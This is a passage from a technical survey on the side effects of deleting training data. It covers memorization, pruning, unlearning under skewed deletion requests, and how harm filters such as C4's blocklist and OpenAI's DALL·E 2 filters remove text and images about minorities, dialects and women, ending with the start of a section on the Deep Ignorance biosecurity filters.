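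Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of images in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. Of these test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. The researchers then trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with and without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training data.

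Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on 888 of the test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Accuracy on the other 91% fell by about 0.2 points.

Some concentration was inevitable, since Feldman and Zhang had picked those test images because they depended on the removed ones. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, which produced almost all of the influences above 0.4. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and these mostly linked similar-looking pictures from different sets of photographs. In MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, Feldman and Zhang found just 35 pairs.

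The researchers also tried a shortcut: they reused the internal features of a network trained on the full data and retrained only its last layer on each subset. Just 38 CIFAR-100 training images then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most memorization therefore happens in the internal features, and an audit that retrains only the last layer would miss nearly all of it.

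### A test with three clusters

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, worked out the theory for data simple enough to analyse exactly. Their data form three round clusters in a row, with typical negative examples at one end, positive examples in the middle, and rare negative examples at the other end. A share p of the negative examples is typical and the remaining 1 − p is rare.

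A linear classifier can draw only one boundary, and the one that separates the typical negatives from the positives leaves nearly all the rare negatives on the wrong side. Half of all examples are negative, and a fraction 1 − p of those are rare, so the classifier's error can't fall much below (1 − p)/2, however far apart the clusters are. With p = 0.9, this floor is 5% of all examples, but the error within the rare cluster is close to 100%. A classifier that can model the rare negatives as a separate cluster doesn't have this floor.

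Bolatov and colleagues also analysed what happens when rare examples are scarcer in training than in testing, as they would be after a deletion that targeted them. If neighbouring clusters are four standard deviations apart, the formula for the more flexible classifier gives an error on the rare cluster of about 8% when rare examples make up 10% of the negative training data, and about 46% when they make up 0.05%. Its error on typical negatives stays near 2%. The classifier still has a cluster in the right place, but gives it so little weight that ambiguous points are assigned to the positive class.

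They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 6,920 sentences from film reviews. They trained every layer in one version and only the last layer in another, which left the second version with little capacity to memorize. As they removed more of the most memorized sentences, the fully trained version's advantage shrank slightly and eventually became statistically insignificant. The theory predicts this, but the result is weak support for it because the change was small, the memorization scores were approximations, and the heaviest removals also took ordinary sentences.

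### How much more can a rare group lose?

Suppose a model's error on a group is proportional to n^−0.3, where n is the number of training examples from that group. Losing 10% of the examples then raises the error by about 3%, and losing half raises it by about 23%.

These percentages are the same for large and small groups, but small groups start from a higher error. Under this rule, a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has about four times the error. If the common group's error is 10% and the rare group's is 40%, deleting a tenth of each group's examples raises the common group's error by 0.3 percentage points and the rare group's by 1.3.

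The difference is larger when the deletion is uneven. If a group supplies 2% of a corpus and a filter deletes half of that group's examples and nothing else, the group's error rate rises by 23%. Deleting the same amount at random, 1% of the corpus, would raise it by 0.3%. Few filters are that uneven, but many flag some groups' text more often than others'.

The rule overestimates the loss for a group that has a lot in common with others, because the model can also learn about that group from their examples. It underestimates the loss for a group with only one or two examples, since a deletion may leave the model nothing to learn from.

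A group's absolute size also matters. Feldman and Zhang trained image classifiers from scratch on about a million pictures or fewer. In the corpus of a modern language model, a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the text may still have billions of words. Its speakers would probably lose little from a small proportional cut, but a rare topic within the dialect could still depend on a few documents.

### Pruning and the weakest classes

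Developers also delete data to save computing. In data pruning, they train a preliminary model, use it to score each example's usefulness, and drop the examples with the lowest scores. Since these deletions don't target harmful content, they show how the choice of examples alone affects weak classes.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five pruning methods with random deletion on standard image datasets, measuring accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps examples on which a preliminary model's confidence fluctuates during training, had arguably the best average accuracy in two settings but did very badly on the worst class. When it cut CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size, it removed some classes completely. It deleted more from the classes that models already classified less accurately, and its high average came from the easy classes.

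Other methods removed more from the easy classes. One of them, EL2N, scores an example by how far the preliminary model's prediction is from the correct label, and it discards the easiest examples. Although these methods kept more of the difficult classes, they rarely improved performance on the worst class much.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain why with two classes, each distributed as a bell curve on a line. The easy class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the hard class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Keeping twice as many hard examples as easy ones moves the best threshold to a point where both error rates are 9.1%. This lowers the hard class's error by three percentage points and raises the average error of the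 two classes by less than one.

Deleting easy examples at random causes this shift because it thins the class everywhere, including near the threshold. A pruning method that deletes the most typical examples thins the middle of the class but keeps all the examples near the threshold, so the threshold barely moves even though the class has shrunk.

One remedy, DRoP, sets how much of each class to keep in proportion to a preliminary model's error on that class, then deletes examples at random within the class. A model trained after half of CIFAR-100 was removed this way had 45.4% accuracy on its worst class, compared with 35.8% for a model trained on all the data. Average accuracy fell by less than 6%. Keeping all the data and giving difficult classes more weight in training raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7%.

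A developer who must delete pirated books or dangerous chemistry cannot choose which examples to delete in order to protect the weak classes. The developer could still remove examples from the strong classes afterwards, losing some average accuracy, but would need to know which group each example belongs to and how well the model does on each group. Group labels exist for CIFAR-100 but not for most web text.

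Light pruning can help weak classes even without such quotas. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Pote and colleagues, in which pruning with EL2N improved under-performing classes as long as 80–90% of the data remained. Their own tests partly support this, since the existing methods usually achieved their highest worst-class accuracy in that range.

The amount of pruning probably explains the difference. Light pruning with a score like EL2N mostly removes redundant examples from easy classes, so the difficult classes lose little and make up a larger share of what remains. Heavy pruning eventually removes examples that these classes need. At 10% of its original size, CIFAR-100 has an average of only 50 pictures per class. The scoring rule also matters, because a method that removes examples from difficult classes first can harm those classes without increasing their share.

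### Deletion requests from one group

Privacy requests are unlikely to come evenly from the whole population. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min et al., 2026) cites studies in which attitudes to privacy varied with economic status, location and education. If old or wealthy people request deletion more often than others, the retained data will underrepresent them.

In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) simulated this with three datasets for predicting income, responses to a bank's marketing campaign, and reoffending. They compared retraining a small neural network with two unlearning methods, SISA and AmnesiacML. AmnesiacML stores the parameter changes from each training batch and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained deleted records.

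Deleting a random 1–20% of the records produced no clear trend in fairness. Even removing half of either the privileged group (such as men, in the income data) or the unprivileged group and then retraining changed the fairness measures only weakly, and every measure of overall performance changed by less than 5%.

In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression on the same income and reoffending data and on a survey of high-school students. They measured the gap between racial groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. They deleted up to 20% of the training data at random or from the majority, and up to 10% from the minority. On the income data, the gap narrowed when the deletions came from the minority. The researchers suggest that the deleted records may have been outliers.

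The gap between groups can shrink even as predictions get worse for everyone, so a smaller gap does not necessarily help the minority. In the income data, the minority made up only about 10% of the examples, so the largest deletion removed nearly all of the minority's examples, and the model's performance dropped sharply.

Oesterling and colleagues also built an unlearning method for models trained with a penalty on unfairness. Its results stayed close to those of retraining with the same penalty, and it generally produced smaller gaps between groups than methods without one. But when few minority records remained in the income data, the results of both the method and retraining with the penalty varied widely from run to run. The penalty compares the two groups, so estimating it reliably requires enough members of each. The researchers also warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make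 a model worse for a group, prompting more of its members to leave.

### Why findings on SISA conflict

SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data and combines their predictions by vote, has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that it was fairer than retraining when the deletions came from one group. Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, concluded that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes. Oesterling and colleagues found its results highly variable and sometimes less fair than those of retraining. Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *FairSISA*, showed that it can reduce fairness in language models too, and proposed correcting the combined predictions.

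Part of the disagreement is about what "minority" means. Koch and Soll were concerned with classes that have few examples, and sharding divides those examples among many models. Suppose a class has 20 examples, spread at random over 20 shards. On average, about seven shards receive none, and their models will never vote for the class. If half of the class is then deleted, about 12 shards have no examples, so the class can no longer win a majority. Bourtoule and colleagues had already found that SISA loses more accuracy on complex tasks when each shard has fewer examples per class.

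The groups that Zhang and colleagues studied, such as men and women, were far larger. Their main favourable result also came from putting the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards. The models for the other shards then needed no retraining and could outvote those that had lost data. On one measure, this arrangement gave the best result in nine of ten combinations of dataset, sensitive feature and deleted group. But it requires the developer to predict who will request deletion, and the simulation assumed that the developer knew.

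That measure, disparate impact, is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. A model trained with SISA could therefore approve men and women for loans at similar rates and still fail on a class with 20 examples.

Sharding lowers accuracy before any deletion, so comparing accuracy before and after deletion would miss most of the damage to small classes. To detect it, a developer would have to compare SISA with a single model trained on all the data.

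### Skewed deletion in language models

Orsingher and colleagues ran a newer test on multimodal language models, which take pictures and text. Their benchmark, FAIRGET, contains 4,000 invented people with 40,000 computer-generated portraits and about 225,000 questions and answers. The researchers balanced the people by age, gender and ethnicity, and gave each one attributes such as income and political orientation. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on half the people and kept the other half to test for bias.

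They then deleted half the data about a single group, such as men with right-wing views. To measure bias, they asked the models about people who were not in the training data and calculated a parity gap, which is zero when the predicted attribute (here, politics) doesn't depend on the protected one (here, gender). The table compares the original models with models retrained without the deleted data. Accuracy is the share of questions about people whose data was kept that the model answered correctly.

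| Model | Half of this group deleted | Parity gap, original | Parity gap, retrained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 67.24% | 67.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 67.23% | 66.26% |
| Idefics3-8B | Right-wing men | 7.08 | 22.00 | 64.78% | 60.77% |
| Idefics3-8B | Adults with low net worth | 0.78 | 12.99 | 64.97% | 63.98% |

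Retraining widened the gap in every case. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and right-wing men, the gap grew sevenfold while accuracy on the retained people rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Because these models were retrained, the bias comes from the missing data and not from a flawed unlearning procedure.

These effects are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues found, although both experiments removed half of a group. One possible explanation is that they chose records differently. Zhang and colleagues deleted men or women regardless of income, which roughly preserved the relationship between sex and income in the data. Orsingher and colleagues chose people by gender and politics together. If men are evenly split between left and right, deleting half of the right-wing men means that only a third of the remaining men are right-wing. A model trained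 on the remaining data can learn that men lean left, and then apply this to men it has never seen. Real requests could have the same effect if, say, wealthy old people are more likely to ask for deletion than poor old people.

Most approximate unlearning methods produced less bias than retraining. Across the two models and two groups in the table, the nine methods had a smaller parity gap than the retrained model in 34 of 36 results. But they had often deleted less. After the removal of right-wing men, the retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 17% of the questions about the deleted people correctly. The model unlearned with gradient ascent had a parity gap of only 1.24, but it still answered 63% of those questions correctly, compared with 75% before unlearning. Much of its apparent fairness may be due to incomplete deletion.

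Orsingher and colleagues' method, FAUN, is designed to remove what the model learned about individuals without changing what it learned about their group. It reduced the gap to 0.18 in the same test, and the resulting model answered 35% of the questions about the deleted people. That is a better compromise than gradient ascent, but still about twice the retrained model's figure.

Retraining can also compensate for the imbalance. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that image classifiers lose less accuracy on the group that dominates the forget set if that group's remaining members are sampled more often during retraining. This can't help a group that has no examples left.

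## Whose text and images do harm filters remove, and does the model change?

When half of the right-wing men were deleted from a training set, the model learned that men lean left. That skew came from the choice of whom to delete, but a harm filter can also skew the data through its mistakes. Even an accurate filter wrongly flags many harmless items, because most text and images are harmless.

### Why an accurate filter deletes mostly benign documents

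Suppose 1% of a million web documents are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would remove 9,500 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so 84% of what it deletes would be harmless. For at least half of the deletions to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the harmless documents.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the documents are in one dialect, that 1% of these are harmful, and that the filter wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The filter removes 95 harmful documents and 1,980 harmless ones in the dialect, or 21% of the dialect's text, compared with 5.9% of the rest of the corpus. The dialect's share of the corpus falls from 1% to 0.84%. If error is proportional to n^−0.3, as in the earlier rule of thumb, the model's error rises by about 7% on the dialect and 2% on everything else. A developer who tracked only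 the overall removal rate would see it rise only from 5.9% to 6.0%.

Developers sometimes accept many false alarms on purpose. OpenAI set its filters for DALL·E 2 to catch as many violent and sexual pictures as possible. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not violate the company's content policy. OpenAI reasoned that it could teach the model more later by fine-tuning.

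### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a public collection of English web text that Google built to train its T5 language models. One of its filters deletes every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list, which includes "sex", was originally meant to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without this blocklist.

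The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these contained 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents were, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, and a single match removes the whole document.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care, though some of the non-sexual clusters contained hate speech.

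The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and measured how strongly each was associated with deletion. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had a stronger association than terms for race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of the deleted documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the deletions in this sample therefore removed the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The harmless documents included text about same-sex marriage and dating, which a model would need to discuss gay people in contexts other than pornography or abuse.

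The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to a variety of English with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

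These rates depend on the accuracy of the dialect classifier, which performs poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the same variety, to check texts that the classifier had labelled as such. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Deleting such lists removes no real writing in the dialect, so the 42% could overstate or understate how much of that writing is lost.

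Grammar gives better evidence that real writing was lost. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving". The blocklist made all 17 less frequent and changed their relative frequency. Dropping the verb "to be", as in "he running", was the most common construction before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Since use of these constructions varies by region and class, the filter may affect some speakers of the dialect more than others.

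The problem extends beyond word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than in African American Language. But removing fewer documents would not be enough to give a model a good picture of the dialect. The native speakers' ratings suggest that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a language model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes, although the raters hardly agreed with one another on either question. Some of the texts were rap lyrics, and some that resembled the dialect were posts by companies' social media accounts.

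### Different filters remove different people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on the same text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents from a 2024 web crawl and looked for the names of people with Wikipedia pages. They used Wikidata, a public database, to sort these people by gender and by whether they were of Western or post-colonial origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter would remove.

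| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (sexual words) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
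| Similarity to Wikipedia (quality) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (quality) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list, which C4 used, removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. FastText and profanity-check had larger ratios but removed less than 1% of any group, and Perspective showed almost no gap. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect on the whole sample is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list.

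The quality filters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. They keep documents that resemble a trusted source, either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of the mentions of Western women, which would raise women's share to 24.7%. These filters are not a substitute for harm filters, because about 90% of the sentences the harm filters flagged passed the Wikipedia filter, and 69% passed the OpenWebText filter.

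*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a common quality filter for pictures, which keeps a picture only if it matches its caption well according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were underrepresented even before filtering.

Part of the gender gap in harm filtering comes from correct flags. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the harm filters removed. Among Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered sample. For men, the occupations in the removed text were similar to those in the original. If more of the people named in pornography are women, even a pornography filter that makes no mistakes will remove more mentions of women than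 of men.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's study probably understates how much a document-level filter removes. For the word lists and toxicity classifiers, they counted flagged sentences, but C4 discards the whole document, including harmless sentences about other people. The study also covers only people with a Wikipedia page, so it can't show what happens to text about ordinary women, or to text that refers to a group without naming anyone.

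### Rates among sentences that are already flagged

Both researchers also worked on *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the audit of pretraining filters that the example about a medical condition came from. It covers the Shutterstock and HateBase lists, the FastText classifier, and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The differences between groups look far larger in this audit. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

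However, the audit calculated these rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. A high rate therefore means that the word list accounts for much of what was flagged about a group, not that it removes much of the group's text. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another. If the word list flags 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100, its rates are 80% and 50%, but it removes only 0.8% of the sentences about the first group and 5% of those about the second.

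For women, Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier test found a gap in the same direction among all mentions, so the difference is probably real. They didn't test transgender people separately, and the audit's figures alone aren't enough to tell whether filters remove more of the text about transgender people.

The regional figures are the most extreme. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America or its people, while FastText flagged 8.1%, HateBERT 0.4% and HateBase 0.2%. Sexual words in nearly all the flagged sentences about the region are a likelier explanation than a general bias against Central Americans, which would probably have raised the other three rates too. These sentences may have come from a few adult sites that list videos or advertisements by nationality. The rates count only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so harmless sentences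 about Central America could not lower them.

The audit doesn't give the number of sentences for each region, but a rate of 0.2% is only possible with at least 400 sentences, so the result is not due to a handful. The sentences could still come from very few websites. The audit's confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, which would make them much too narrow if hundreds of sentences shared a template. Counting each website once would be a simple check.

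For the audit, two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The similarity to the base-rate example, where 84% of deletions were benign, is partly a coincidence. The researchers chose sentences on which the automated systems tended to disagree, so the sample contained more difficult cases than a filter's typical output. The two students agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

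### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

None of these audits involved training a model. A filter could remove twice as much text about one group as about another and still leave enough for the model to learn everything it would have learned without the filter. Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on C4 will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not test this. They did find one effect on T5's tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Because the tokenizer was built from the filtered corpus, it has no unit for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

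OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent imagery when asked for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filters removed more images of women than of men. Even if the dataset contained about as many women as men, it may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, so the classifiers correctly flagged more images of them. The classifiers may also have been more likely to flag harmless images of women by mistake. Better classifiers would fix only the mistakes, so the remedy depends on how much each cause contributed.

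To measure the skew, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The number of captions with "woman" fell by 14% and the number with "man" by 6%, so the ratio of women to men fell by about 8.5%. That seems too small to explain the "ceo" pictures. If 20% of the pictures of chief executives had shown women, an 8.5% fall in the ratio would have left 18.6%. Either the filters removed a far larger share of the women in pictures of chief executives than in the dataset as a whole, or the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. OpenAI published no counts of the generated pictures, so it is hard to tell how much they changed.

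### Reweighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI corrected the skew without restoring any deleted pictures, by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had removed at higher rates. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Giving each remaining dog picture double weight makes the two equal again.

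For real pictures, nobody has a list of all the categories that a filter has affected. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. It then gave each remaining picture the weight

**w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).**

If the classifier thinks there is an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The formula works because, when the classifier is trained on equal numbers of pictures from each dataset, this ratio equals p/q, where p is how common that kind of picture is in the unfiltered data and q is how common it is in the filtered data. Multiplying q by p/q restores p. For the dogs, p is 1/2 and q is 1/3, so the weight is 1.5. For the cats, it is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which offsets the filtered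 data having half as many dogs as cats.

The classifier must not be so accurate that it can tell exactly which pictures the filter would remove, because it would then give all the surviving pictures equal weights and the imbalance would remain. If the filter keeps a share k of the data, every surviving picture is 1/k times as common in the filtered data as in the unfiltered data, so its weight would be k, whatever it shows. OpenAI avoided this with a deliberately simple classifier, a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but could not tell whether the filter would remove a particular picture.

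After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the weighted captions were each within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights, and its images became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where the two had differed. Those prompts are the only evidence that the model itself improved, because the 1% figure describes the captions.

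Reweighting aims only to restore the unfiltered distribution, in which most chief executives were already men. It also can't help a group with no pictures left. If only a few remain, the model has to rely heavily on them, so it has less variety to learn from than in the original data and may be more likely to memorize them.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for important subcategories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. In early testing, the people in the model's pictures were mostly white, young and female. The training data, the captions and the users' prompts had also changed, so the reversal of the bias can't be credited to the looser filters. OpenAI responded to the skew by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a more diverse range of people, so the pictures users see no longer reflect the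 training data alone.

### Language models trained on filtered text

The most direct test for language models comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4 and on three versions of it filtered with Perspective. The filters removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, leaving 85%, 57% and 22% of the data respectively.

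These thresholds explain why Perspective removed so much more here than in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, where it flagged about 0.1% of mentions at a threshold of 0.8. Perspective's scores are meant to be probabilities, so a threshold of 0.05 deletes documents that are very likely harmless. Only about 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter deleted 78% of the corpus. It is therefore hard to predict a filter's side effects without knowing its threshold.

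Filtering the training data did reduce toxicity. Welbl and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of many harmless prompts and measured how often Perspective rated at least one of them toxic. This happened 44% of the time for the model trained on unfiltered C4 and 17% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered version. Filtering the first model's output instead of its training data reduced the rate to 5%.

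The researchers also found that the detoxified models were worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. They report that the models became less able to write about these groups, even positively. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets, but a model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have been a useful control for dataset size.

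Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, report more dramatic numbers, but most of these have nothing to do with filtering training data. They applied four methods to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI:

- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on online comments that people had labelled as non-toxic.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
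- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic one.

Only fine-tuning trains the main model on filtered data. (GeDi's smaller model also learns from labelled comments, but GPT-2 itself stays the same.)

Xu and colleagues tested the models on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African-American English, and on tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets about minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and the strongest setting of GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400. These figures, which often come up in discussions of data filtering, measure the effect of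 a classifier or a second model interfering with the writing, not the effect of removing training data.

Fine-tuning on filtered comments also raised perplexity more on African-American English and on tweets about minorities, and longer fine-tuning widened the gap. Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 tweets by GPT-2 and four detoxified models, and rated all but the fine-tuned model's as less fluent than GPT-2's. But the fine-tuned model, like the other three, tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

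Even this experiment differs from filtering before training. GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered web text, and fine-tuning on comments made it forget some of that. The comments also differed from tweets in style, which by itself would raise perplexity on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but they compared the fine-tuned model only with the original GPT-2. A second model fine-tuned on a random sample of comments, including toxic ones, would have separated the effect of filtering from that of fine-tuning on comments.

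Their explanation of the bias applies to filters as well. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text that deserves the label. A classifier trained on these labels learns that both the dialect and the identity words are signs of toxicity. Better annotators would help with the dialect. For the identity words, the classifier needs many more harmless examples that contain them. (Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity, which is a separate effect from losing a dialect.)

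### When average quality doesn't fall

A recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with 1.2 billion parameters on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. An automatic classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2%) of the 7.94 million pictures in the original dataset. One version left out all the flagged pictures, and others repeated some of them to raise their share to as much as 9.6%. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

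| Measure | 0% unsafe training pictures | 1.2% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 16.6% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| FID (lower is better) | 28.1 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| CLIPScore (higher is better) | 0.261 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| ImageReward (higher is better) | −1.226 | −1.191 | −1.214 |

The last three rows measure quality. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, CLIPScore measures how well pictures match their captions, and ImageReward predicts which pictures people would prefer. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering reduces quality only negligibly. The differences are tiny, although the fully filtered model had the worst FID and ImageReward of the seven main models.

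The safety benefit varies more between training runs than the table suggests. Across five training seeds, the average rate of unsafe outputs from the model trained on fully filtered data ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. The overall average was 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for the models trained on the original data, so filtering still helped.

The study's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the study reports no results by gender, ethnicity or any other subgroup, and its quality measures could easily miss the side effect that OpenAI found. If a model draws a man every time it is asked for "a ceo", each picture can still match the caption and look just as good. CLIPScore and ImageReward score pictures one at a time, so neither would detect that women no longer appear. FID compares whole sets of pictures, but a change confined to a few kinds of prompt would barely affect it.

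Friedrich and colleagues also removed a smaller share of their pictures, 1.2%, while OpenAI removed about 5%, most of them harmless. Nearly all the experiments in *No Safe Dose* used pictures made by other image generators, which may show a different mix of people than web photographs do. The researchers trained one filtered model on 1.5 million real pictures, but they used it to measure safety and did not train an unfiltered model on the same source for comparison.

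In their results, filtering helped only on prompts that sought unsafe content. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training data contained. A skew like the one in OpenAI's "ceo" pictures would instead affect ordinary users.

They also found that some categories of flagged pictures affect unsafe outputs much more than others. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures, but adding all the flagged pictures raised unsafe outputs in that category by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and unsafe outputs in that category rose by 1.8 points. This supports narrow filters like those OpenAI adopted for DALL·E 3, since removing a few categories could bring most of the benefit. But OpenAI found that women were overrepresented in sexual imagery, so the category most useful to remove may also be the one whose removal is most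 likely to skew the data by gender.

Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models to researchers, who could use them to test for OpenAI's side effect without any new training. They could give the 0% and 1.2% models a few hundred neutral prompts about occupations, with several seeds for each model, and count the men and women in the pictures.

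## Does removing dangerous knowledge weaken nearby science?

Toxicity filters mostly remove a style of text, while other filters remove knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Removing knowledge is most likely to cause side effects in related subjects. A paper on engineered viruses also contains information used in gene therapy, so deleting it could make a model worse at legitimate biology.

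### What the Deep Ignorance filters removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then on 50 billion in a final "annealing" stage with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions. The filtering was meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which the researchers measured with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones.

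The filter has two stages. The first checks documents against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target topics. Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, where a small classifier evaluates the text itself.

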